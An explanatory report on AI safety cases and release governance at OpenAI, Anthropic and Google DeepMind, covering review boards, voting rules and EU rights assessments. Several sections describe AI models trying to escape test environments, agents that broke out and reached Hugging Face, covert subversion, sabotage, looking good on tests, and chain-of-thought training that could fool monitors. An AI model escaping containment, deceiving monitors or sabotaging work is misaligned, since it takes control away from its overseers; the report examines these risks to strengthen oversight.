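Once the inability argument fails, the safety case depends more on safeguards. These have to stop human attackers, who may be using other AI tools, from misusing the model, and stop the model itself from taking unauthorised actions. Safeguards against unauthorised action become less certain with every gain in the model's ability. OpenAI therefore has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside its test environments, get past security boundaries and contact agents that they should be isolated from. If the models fail, that is good evidence that the safeguards can contain them, but OpenAI has to repeat the tests with stronger models.

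The argument from trust does not depend on the model being weak or confined. But evidence for it is hard to find, because a capable enough untrustworthy model could behave well whenever it suspects a test. In November 2026 Apollo Research agreed to examine four claims about whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company's intentions, which it calls subversion. The claims, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The claims about tests and internal use depend heavily on the one about detection, because finding no subversion would be weak evidence if Apollo could not recognise it.

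OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, and more on alignment once a model has wider access. This is sensible, but OpenAI then needs its best evidence that the model is trustworthy just as it loosens the other protections.

### How doubts combine

Suppose a safety case needs three claims to hold, and each is 95 per cent likely. If they are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent. With ten such claims it would be 60 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of all three, a reviewer would need to be more than 98 per cent sure of each.

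The remaining 14 per cent is the chance that at least one claim is false, which is different from the chance of a disaster. A company might overstate how well its filter works and still avoid a disaster because nobody dangerous happens to use the model. But it could no longer rely on the argument to show that the risk is acceptable.

Claims that share an assumption tend to fail together. If three such claims are each 95 per cent likely, this overlap raises the chance that all three hold, to at most 95 per cent. The danger is that people often take the shared assumption for granted when they estimate how likely each claim is. Suppose all three estimates assume that the model behaved naturally during testing, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it did not. If the argument fails in that case, its overall chance of holding is 0.9 × 0.95³, or about 77 per cent.

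Shared assumptions do much more damage when safeguards are meant to back each other up. If any one of three safeguards is enough to prevent harm, and each fails independently 5 per cent of the time, all three will fail together in only 1 in 8,000 cases. If there is also a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that disables all three, they will fail together in about 1 in 100 cases.

A single training error could weaken several safeguards at once. Developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, or *chain of thought* (CoT). Grading this reasoning during reinforcement learning might teach the model to write reasoning that looks good, which would make every safeguard that relies on reading it less reliable. OpenAI found that it had accidentally done this kind of grading. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research examined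 OpenAI's evidence that the error had not damaged monitoring and mostly agreed with the company's analysis.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Risk Reports* are among the closest things to published safety cases for frontier models. In the initial trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with separate reviews by an internal team and METR.

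The pilot used evidence up to 20 August 2025, but Anthropic (2025) did not finalise it until 26 October, five months after releasing Claude Opus 4, the model it assessed. A safety case finished that late cannot affect the release, though this one did not need to because Anthropic had already judged Opus 4 to be below the threshold at which its policy would require such a report. Anthropic has since added Risk Reports to its policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) has separate sections on their contents, redactions and external review.

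The reports are mostly about a model that is already doing important work. In the threat Anthropic describes, a powerful organisation uses a model heavily, for instance to write critical code, and the model uses this access to plant security flaws or manipulate decisions. The model might pursue dangerous goals persistently or only in some situations, or it might make an innocent mistake where the stakes are high.

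Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) addresses this threat with numbered claims. Claim 1 covers what to expect of the new model before testing it, based on experience with earlier models, the behaviour that training rewards, and the difficulty of producing coherently or subtly misaligned models for research. Claim 2 covers the results of the alignment assessment. Numbering the claims makes it easier for a critic to accept the test results while disputing what Anthropic infers from earlier models.

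Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assesses a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. It examines whether training might have taught the model to look good on tests without behaving better. It also considers abilities the model would need to do harm unnoticed, such as reasoning without writing its thoughts down, keeping secrets and acting carefully. The report therefore combines an argument that the model can be trusted with an argument that it lacks the ability to do such harm.

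Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for its previous models. Its monitoring and alignment assessment had improved since Claude Opus 4.6, but it had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic did not think these errors posed significant risks at this level of capability, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

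Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the errors, but they are also a reason to doubt that the parts of its argument are independent. Sloppy work can weaken the training, the tests of the training and the monitoring meant to catch what the tests missed. Another problem with the rating is that risk can rise from one model to the next and still be "very low", so readers need to know how much more it could rise before Anthropic would hold a model back. Webull reports that in August Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings.

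### OpenAI's proposal for training

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal would require the argument earlier, before a frontier reinforcement learning run could start or continue. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and offers initial guidelines for working toward them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to each new stage.

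The guidelines require the developer to address alignment, containment and monitoring. For alignment, people and AI agents check the training exercises for faults that would let a model score well by cheating. Automated graders must not see the model's written reasoning, which should prevent the accidental grading of reasoning that Redwood reviewed. For containment, the developer attacks its own test environments and keeps tamper-proof records of its agents' actions. For monitoring, urgent alerts go to a person on call, and the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an alert in time.

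The team also has to defend its argument. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, 卜 explains that another team member writes a dissent report, looking for weaknesses in the case and estimating the risk separately. The training team must respond before the case goes to senior leaders, who can veto the run. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if a newly found problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case.

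thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI implemented them fully. But he doubts they would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and worries about their habit of enumerating risks. A developer can deal with every item on its list and still miss a danger that nobody thought to include. He would also count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This seems right, because a blocked attempt is good news about the safeguard but evidence against the claim that the model can be trusted.

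### The Nimrod and the case against safety cases

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that escaped fuel had most likely ignited on a hot pipe. The design had contained this danger for decades. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, and the review found that a competent one would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

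He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for about thirty years. People therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. When BAE Systems handed the work over, it had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open and more than 30 per cent unclassified.

Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the format itself encourages this failure. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that confirmation bias will lead people whose task is to show that a system is safe to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She wants engineers to try to show how the system could be unsafe, starting early in the design, when they can still change it cheaply. She also noted that there was little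 evidence on whether safety cases made systems safer.

Her criticism applies with more force to AI companies, which write their own cases, earn money from the release and have test results that can be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic's first claim in February, about experience with earlier models, also resembles the thirty-year assumption about the Nimrod. Anthropic's claim is weaker in one respect, because a new model is a different system, while the Nimrod was the same aircraft throughout. But Anthropic then tests the new model, so the claim is not just an unexamined assumption.

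Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases" and making them short and easy to understand. Anthropic's "risk reports" follow the advice about the name, but its August report is 186 pages long. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the amount of new and sometimes alarming information in it. But the length makes the report harder to challenge, because few other people will read all of it and critics have to find a weak step in the argument before they can attack it.

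### Independent challenge, dissent and defeating evidence

One reply to Leveson is to let the developer write the case and have someone else challenge it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how this has worked in other industries. An outside reviewer can catch a weak argument, as METR did when it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research.

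But the Nimrod had an independent reviewer too. The Ministry of Defence had hired another company, QinetiQ, to advise on the safety case, and Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had supported the work without checking it properly. An independent reviewer needs a reason to look for faults, and enough time and access to find them. Access is already in dispute at OpenAI. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the company's four outside assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees. She values those conversations because employees can tell an assessor what the written evidence leaves out. OpenAI says it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

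Written dissent, as in OpenAI's guidelines, uses people who already know the system. It also leaves a record that investigators can check after an accident to see whether anyone raised the problem and how the team answered. However, a colleague assigned to disagree may raise only mild objections, particularly if their teams will work together on the next model. In experiments that the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, people who faced a genuine dissenter thought more originally than people who faced someone playing devil's advocate. A company would therefore do better to have someone who already doubts the case write the dissent.

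The reply closest to Leveson's view is to build the safety case from failed attempts to refute it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University call this *eliminative argumentation*. The developer lists reasons why each claim might be false and tries to rule them out, and its confidence depends on how many serious doubts it has removed. For the misuse filter, the company would have started with "a patient group will get through eventually" instead of "the filter stops 95 per cent of groups", and it would have noticed the confusion between requests and groups before a reviewer did. Confirmation bias can still affect which doubts the developer lists, so outsiders and dissenters should be able to add their own.

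Some doubts will arise only after approval. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that a finding should lapse automatically when a key assumption fails, which they warn can happen within days or weeks. The same rule would work for a safety case. If someone published a reliable jailbreak for a filter the case relied on, the approval would end at once, and the company would have to make its case again before it could continue offering the model.

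## Choosing who decides and what they can stop

Once a developer has made its safety case, someone has to accept it, reject it or send it back. Companies often give part of this work to a review body, which they may call an ethics board, a safety council or an advisory group. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) covers the choices a company faces in setting one up. Schuett and colleagues regard the board as an extra layer of defence, because it mostly supports or duplicates work that others in the company already do. This can backfire if other teams check less carefully because they expect the board to find their mistakes, so the company has to tell everyone what the board will and will not examine.

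### Advice or a veto

A body with a veto can stop a release that the chief executive wants. Schuett and colleagues think boards with binding powers are likely to be more effective, and that creating one is a more credible commitment to safety. They also expect many companies to refuse, since a veto takes power away from management, and the law may limit how much power a company can hand over. In 2023, the only ethics board they knew of that could make binding decisions was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on whether posts may stay on Facebook and Instagram. A ruling against Meta over a post does the company far less harm than a blocked model release would do to an AI developer.

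A company can ignore even a binding veto from an outside board. The veto rests on a contract, so the worst legal consequence of ignoring it is liability for breaking that contract. If the release is worth more than the penalty, the company may release the system anyway and pay the penalty.

Advisory bodies are easier to create, and they leave the decision with the people who answer for the whole company. An advisory body's members can still put pressure on management by publishing their advice or resigning in protest. Employees might threaten to leave, and shareholders might object. But this pressure depends on people finding out about the disagreement and caring enough to act.

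A company could also give its ethics board limited power to stop a release. It could let its directors override the ethics board only by a majority at least as large as the board's own. If eight of ten ethics board members voted to hold a model, at least 80 per cent of the directors would have to vote to release it. Or the company could let the ethics board delay a release for a fixed time, long enough to investigate a concern, but not block it permanently.

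Voting rules can make a veto much weaker than it looks. If the board has to vote to stop a release, the release goes ahead when too few members attend, whereas a rule requiring the board's approval would hold it back. Schuett and colleagues also warn that a board cannot respond to an emergency if it meets only when the company asks. Meta's board needs eight weeks' notice to meet in person, and some AI developers would have replaced the model under discussion by then. It can meet remotely at two days' notice, or less in an emergency.

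### Inside or outside the company

An internal board consists of employees, who know how the company works and whom to ask when a report leaves something out. But management can disband the board or punish its members, who also depend on good relations with the people they are supposed to challenge. This makes it harder for them to argue against a profitable release.

An external board is a separate legal entity. Its members can put the public's interests before the company's, and it could work for several developers and learn from each. But the board takes longer to get information and sees only what is public or what the company agrees to share.

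Because the two kinds of board have different weaknesses, a developer could use both. Employees would examine the model and write down their concerns, and outsiders would have the power to delay its release. Some outsiders could also attend research meetings to hear about problems before they appear in a formal report.

### Appointment, removal and money

The first members matter most, because a bad choice can destroy a board before it has done anything. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee with enough time and expertise should choose them, and that the board should then choose later members itself. If the company keeps making the appointments, it can change the board's direction over the years without overruling it.

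Schuett and colleagues would allow a board member to be removed only by a special majority and for a serious reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and never for how the member decided a case. A company can still get around this protection by keeping terms short. If the chief executive decides each year whether to reappoint members, a member who objects to a release in March may not be on the board the next March.

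Members also need time. Many companies would struggle to find qualified people who can serve full-time, but somebody who gives an hour or two a week might need a month just to read Anthropic's 186-page August risk report. The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, met officially twice a year.

Axon paid its ethics board members $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. Members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly earn six-figure salaries. A company that pays board members well can reasonably expect serious work from them, but if it pays them directly, it can also threaten to stop. Meta reduces this problem by funding a trust several years in advance, and the trust pays for the board. The arrangement is not fully independent, since Meta appoints the trustees.

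### What reviewers see and what they write down

A company can mislead its reviewers without lying, by emphasising the reassuring results, hiding an alarming one deep in a long document, or sending everything the night before the meeting. Schuett and colleagues expect managers' reports to be too positive and whistleblowers' reports to be too negative. They think internal auditors and outside assessors are probably the most objective, and they advise boards to compare several sources. A board also needs the right to ask for more information or testing. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for instance, receives reports on a model's abilities and safeguards, and can request further tests or an independent expert's opinion.

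A record of dissent should show what a reviewer objected to, when, and what the decider did about it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to write this record before they act on the decision. It would include who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, and whether the company could still stop or undo it. Someone would add the outcome later. If an objection is recorded only after the release, the record shows that the company heard it, but not that it could have changed anything.

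They would publish the decider's name but keep the challenger's name confidential, so that junior employees can object without risking their careers. OpenAI's 2025 rules require it to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary, with some limits on sensitive information. This lets staff notice when a release goes against the group's advice, but the public relies on what OpenAI chooses to disclose or what employees leak.

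### Who can stop a release at three companies

The Safety Advisory Group is OpenAI's main internal review body. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, it reviews each release that the framework covers and recommends going ahead, asks for more evidence or proposes stronger safeguards. It is meant to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive or a designee makes the go/no-go decision and can do so without the group's participation. The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair.

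The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which rates AI companies on safety, recommends that OpenAI stop letting its leadership override the group. That would give the group a veto. But OpenAI would have to change the appointment rules too, or its leadership could get the answers it wanted by choosing different members.

The board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, is above the chief executive and can reverse a release decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. When OpenAI made the committee independent, The Decoder reported that it could, along with the full board, delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee's first chair was Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

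People disagree about how strong this power is. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right to approve the company's actions, including releases. It calls the Hugging Face incident the most significant test of this arrangement so far. The incident happened during testing, which a power over releases alone would not cover.

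These rules may have changed, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August. In November it wrote that its decisions on whether a model's protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 framework the group had to review every covered release, so the new wording could mean the group has a smaller role. It could also mean only that OpenAI now makes more kinds of safety decisions, such as whether to let employees use a model, and does not send all of them to the group.

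If a company breaks up the team that assesses its systems' risks, its review body keeps its formal powers but may have much less evidence to base a decision on. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the company could release a model that might have reached a dangerous threshold only if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, both approved. Either could therefore stop a release, which gave the officer more power than OpenAI's advisory group has. But the officer was not independent of the business, since Anthropic gave the job in 2024 to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Anthropic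 has since rewritten the policy, so these rules may no longer fully apply.

Under the same policy, Anthropic had to notify its board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust when it approved such a release. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They can influence who runs the company by electing some of its directors, but that would be a very slow way to stop a release planned for next week. Anthropic also said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

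Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework requires a suitable governance body to approve the safety case before a model with dangerous abilities becomes generally available. It gives three internal councils as examples: the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Because these are only examples, an outsider cannot tell which council will decide in a particular case, or what happens if two disagree.

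| Body | Can it delay a release? | Who can overrule it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (2025 rules) | No, it can only recommend a delay | The chief executive or a designate |
| OpenAI's chief executive or designate (2025 rules) | Yes | The board |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes, along with the full board | Critics and OpenAI describe its independent power differently |
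| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (May 2025 rules) | Yes, by refusing approval | The board, which can change the policy |
| Anthropic's board | Yes, through its authority over the chief executive | Nobody directly, but the trust and shareholders elect its members |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Not directly | A large majority of shareholders can change its powers |
| Google DeepMind's councils (February 2025 rules) | Yes, by refusing to approve a safety case | Probably Google's senior management |

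At all three companies, employees who gain from the company's success make the day-to-day decisions. Outsiders have the most influence at OpenAI, through its board committee, and at Anthropic, through its trust, but they have the least direct access to the evidence.

### Three boards that failed

In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member external council to advise it on AI ethics. The council was to meet four times a year, and Google planned to publish a summary of its discussions. Employees objected to two members, especially Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, whose views on transgender rights and immigration they opposed. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove her, and another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned in protest. Google closed the council about a week after announcing it.

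Schuett and colleagues use the case to show how much depends on the first appointments. A committee that had consulted employees beforehand might have discovered the problem while it was still easy to fix. The ease with which Google closed the council shows how little protection such a body has, though Google was not silencing a critic, since the council had not yet criticised anything. The council would also have had no power to stop a release, and because it was to meet every three months, it would often have heard about one too late.

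Axon's ethics board lasted longer. The company consulted the board for three years, and the board published two annual reports. In June 2022, soon after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced plans to develop drones armed with Tasers for use in schools. It had not consulted the board on this plan, and a few weeks earlier a majority of members had opposed even a small police trial of such drones. Nine of the eleven members resigned, by Schuett and colleagues' count.

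The case shows that a company can listen to an advisory board for years and still ignore it on the decision that matters most. A right to be consulted before any announcement would have helped, if the company faced a penalty for violating it. The resignations had an effect, because Axon paused the project as they became public, but members can resign only once. Later that year Axon set up a new council with the narrower job of giving feedback on a limited number of products.

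On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI used its power to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It gave few details. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered them jobs. Many of these employees stood to make money from a planned sale of shares. Within five days the board agreed to bring Altman back, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

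A law firm that investigated for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the board had removed Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The case is therefore only partly an example of a safety board losing to commercial interests, as people sometimes describe it. It does show that legal authority may not be enough if employees and investors can make a decision impossible to carry out. The board might have kept some of their support by explaining its reasons. It also had only a drastic way to control the company, which was to remove a popular chief executive. Holding back one product would probably have provoked less resistance.

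The board may not have known enough to use a narrower power anyway. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A body that can stop releases needs someone with a duty to tell it about them beforehand.

### Why committees reach different decisions

Even well-designed review bodies might reach different decisions on the same evidence. Medicine offers a way to check this, because researchers running a study at several hospitals often need approval from a separate ethics committee at each.

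Lee Green and colleagues submitted one observational study to the committees at 43 American veterans' medical sites and reported the results in 2006. One committee decided that the study needed no review, and another rejected it as too risky. The rest approved it after a quick or a full review. Approval took from 52 to 798 days.

In an earlier experiment, published in 1982, Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz sent the same three deliberately flawed protocols to committees at several American universities. The committees reached different decisions, and even those that agreed often gave different reasons. A possible explanation comes from the sociologist Laura Stark, who observed committees at work and found that members tend to rely on their own committee's past decisions, so each committee gradually develops its own idea of what is acceptable.

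Some of the variation may be reasonable, since hospitals treat different patients and know their own researchers. It is also hard to say which committees were right. Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed the research on American committees in 2011 and found plenty of evidence of inconsistency, but no study that had measured how well committees protect participants.

An AI company usually has only one committee review a release, so nobody finds out whether another committee would have decided differently. The company could test this by occasionally giving the same safety case to two groups that do not talk to each other. If they disagree, the company can find out whether one group missed something or the standard was too vague. Publishing past decisions would also make it easier for others to notice when a committee treats similar models differently.

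### Three reviewers and two voting rules

Suppose three reviewers examine a model independently. Each objects to a dangerous model 70 per cent of the time and to a safe one 10 per cent of the time.

If one "no" is enough to block a release, a dangerous model gets through only when all three reviewers miss the danger. The chance of this is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3 per cent, so the reviewers stop about 97 per cent of dangerous models. A safe model gets through only if none of them objects. The chance of this is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, so they also stop about 27 per cent of safe models.

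Under majority vote, at least two of the three reviewers have to object. For a dangerous model, the chance that exactly two object is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1 per cent, and the chance that all three do is 0.7³, or 34.3 per cent, for a total of about 78 per cent. For a safe model, the total is 3 per cent.

| What it takes to block a release | Share of dangerous models blocked | Share of safe models blocked |
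|---|---|---|
| One "no" out of three | 97% | 27% |
| Two out of three | 78% | 3% |
| All three | 34% | 0.1% |

Which rule is better depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that 5 in every 100 models are dangerous. For every 100 models reviewed, the one-"no" rule would catch about one more dangerous model than majority vote and needlessly hold about 23 more safe ones. It is therefore better if releasing a dangerous model does more harm than about 24 needless delays. That is clearly true of a model that might help someone kill thousands of people, but not of one that might give bad restaurant advice.

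When a single reviewer's objection can stop a release, the developer can keep needless delays short by treating the objection as a reason to pause and investigate. One reviewer could hold the model for two weeks while others test the specific concern, and the release would go ahead if the test ruled out the danger. However, the reviewers might come under pressure to drop an objection as the two weeks ran out.

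These figures depend on the reviewers making mistakes independently, which they will not do if they all read the same evidence. If a test fails to reveal a danger, all three will probably miss it.

Suppose the shared test report hides the danger in 20 per cent of dangerous models, and no reviewer objects to those models. To catch 70 per cent overall, each reviewer must catch 87.5 per cent of the rest. The one-"no" rule now stops only 80 per cent of dangerous models instead of 97 per cent, so about seven times as many get through. Majority vote falls only from 78 to 77 per cent. Giving several reviewers a veto has lost nearly all of its main advantage, and adding more reviewers would not restore it if they all read the same report.

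A developer can make its reviewers more independent by giving them different evidence. One could read records of internal use, another could run their own tests, and a third could interview the people who trained the model. They should also write down their verdicts before they meet, because the first or most senior person to speak may otherwise influence the others. The reviewers would still share some blind spots, particularly if they all trained in the same field or used to work at the same company.

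### A named owner and a tested stop

Voting also makes it hard to say who was responsible. If nine people approve a model that later causes a disaster, each can blame the other eight. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want a named person to be responsible for every important decision, and the public to be able to ask that person afterwards why they made it.

A company that claims to control its models would have to publish four things: the owner's name, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that someone else can check, and evidence that someone has used the power to stop or tested it in front of independent observers. Rosenbacke and colleagues are most interested in the number of decisions that changed after a challenge. A count of stops is harder to interpret, because a high count might mean either that reviewers are alert or that the company keeps producing unsafe models.

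The named owner has to be senior enough to take real responsibility for the decision. Challengers need pay and promotion that do not depend on the decision going ahead. They also need protection from punishment, like workers at Toyota who can pull a cord to stop the production line. The rule would also cover the decisions that lead up to a release. For AI agents that run unsupervised, the company would record an owner, a purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date. In a 2026 survey for a company that sells control tools, 82 per cent of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved, a figure Rosenbacke and colleagues treat as rough.

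OpenAI already meets part of this standard. Its rules make the chief executive or a designate responsible for each release decision, though outsiders may not know which of them made a given decision. It has also used its power to stop, by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and by suspending training in September. In the September case, monitors flagged within 15 minutes that a model had reached the internet, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

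OpenAI also ran its new monitoring system on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. It estimated that the system would have alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but it comes from OpenAI itself, and the system's designers already knew what had happened. The simulation also didn't test whether anyone would have acted on the alert. In July the people who saw it would have had to interrupt an important test, possibly over the objections of the team running it. A drill can check whether staff would do that, but OpenAI gave drills a lower priority in its 2025 framework, in favour of continuous attacks on its safeguards.

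Personal responsibility can also make people too cautious, or cautious in the wrong way. Surgeons can lower their death rates by refusing to operate on the sickest patients, and an executive can avoid blame by choosing the option that is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues would reduce this problem by judging how the owner made the decision instead of how it turned out. An owner who disclosed the evidence and answered each warning in writing would have a good defence even if the model later caused harm. But this could encourage owners to produce careful paperwork for decisions they have already made.

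Another objection is that disasters rarely have a single cause. If a hundred people made small mistakes, naming one of them may satisfy the public while the company leaves the other causes uncorrected. The company might even choose an owner it considers expendable. The proposal partly addresses this with a record of everyone who supplied evidence or raised a challenge, though Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that some failures will not be traceable to one person.

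Publishing who can stop a system also shows attackers and lobbyists whom to pressure. A named owner is useless if the model acts faster than a person can respond or the shutdown does not work. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest requiring two people to agree before an irreversible decision is made. They do not claim to have shown that their measures would work.

The objections are strongest against using the owner's name mainly to assign blame. They are weaker against testing the stop, because a test takes little effort and can reveal a problem before it matters. A developer could start with an unannounced drill in which a reviewer orders a halt to a real training run, and time how long the halt takes. If somebody senior cancels the order, the developer learns that this person has the final say.

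## Judging effects on people when goals are disputed

Reviewers who can stop a release also need criteria for identifying systems that treat people badly. "Human-centred" is too vague to be one, because almost any product team can claim that its system serves people.

### Four criteria that reviewers can check

| Criterion | Question for the reviewer | Evidence that could count against the system |
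|---|---|---|
| Users' wellbeing and autonomy | Are people better off for using it, by their own later judgement, and could they stop? | Users regret decisions they made on its advice, or do worse than similar people without it |
| People who never chose to use it | Who bears the effects without having a say? | Nobody on the developer's list of affected people has spoken to the developer |
| Work | What happens to the jobs and skills of people who do this task now? | Pilot customers plan job cuts, or their staff can no longer spot the system's mistakes |
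| Ability to contest a decision | Can a person find out, object and get a wrong decision reversed? | Random checks find many errors that nobody appealed |

A product's effect on wellbeing is hard to measure because people choose how much they use it. In March 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 people. The heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. But the researchers had randomly assigned the type of conversation, not the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more. To find out whether the chatbot made people lonelier, a developer would have to give access to a randomly chosen group and compare them with people who had to wait.

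For the second criterion, reviewers can start by listing the people and groups a system could affect. Ziosi and colleagues describe an engineering standard on wellbeing that does this for self-driving cars. Its list includes drivers, passengers, pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates. A general-purpose model could affect almost anyone, so its developer would have to make a separate list for each major use.

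A formal right to appeal can do little to protect people. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a computer system to accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment benefit fraud. They could appeal, but the state had sent many of the notices to online accounts that people no longer checked. When the state later reviewed about 22,000 of the fully automated decisions, it found that 93 per cent were wrong.

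Counting successful appeals would not have revealed the problem. Suppose a system refuses 2,000 applications a year, 300 of them wrongly. If one in ten refused applicants appeals, whether or not the refusal was wrong, and every justified appeal succeeds, the office will reverse 30 decisions. A manager might conclude that 1.5 per cent of refusals are wrong, when the true rate is 15 per cent. Rechecking a random sample of 200 refusals would find about 30 errors and give roughly the right rate.

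### A rights assessment, step by step

Under Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, some organisations must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to *high-risk* systems, such as those that help decide who gets public benefits. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and businesses that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. The EU has postponed the rules for these uses to 2 December 2027, according to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*.

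*Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, an article that RGPD reproduces online, sets out six parts of such an assessment. Suppose a city council wants to use a program that scores applications for housing benefit.

| What Article 27 asks for | What the council might write |
|---|---|
| How it will use the system | The program scores each application, and a clerk decides |
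| How long and how often | Two years, about 10,000 applications a year |
| Who is likely to be affected | Applicants and their families, especially those with irregular incomes |
| The specific risks of harm to them | A wrong refusal, after which a family loses its home |
| How people will oversee it | Clerks can overrule any score and must write their own reasons for a refusal |
| What it will do if the harm happens | Pay the benefit during an appeal, and stop using the scores if audits find that more than 5 per cent of refusals are wrong |

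The fourth part is the hardest, because the council has to compare very different harms. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for EU-funded AI researchers that could help. The researchers rate likelihood and severity separately for each right, using four levels without numerical scores, and do not average the results across rights. If the council rated the risk to privacy as low and the risk to housing as very high, an average would put the system somewhere in the middle and hide how severe the harm was to the family that lost its home.

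The council would know more about these harms if it asked applicants. But the European Commission's *Recital 96*, which explains the purpose of Article 27, says only that organisations "could involve" representatives of affected groups. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) includes a section on participation in its advice to researchers, but this is not official EU guidance. The Commission is also collecting comments on a draft questionnaire for organisations to fill in (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

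When the council finishes the assessment, it must send the results to the authority that supervises AI systems on the market. Article 27 does not require the council to wait for approval, nor does it set a limit on acceptable harm. The council chose the 5 per cent limit in the example itself, and without that limit the assessment would have no standard. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that the article sets a minimum, so national authorities may scrutinise systems more strictly.

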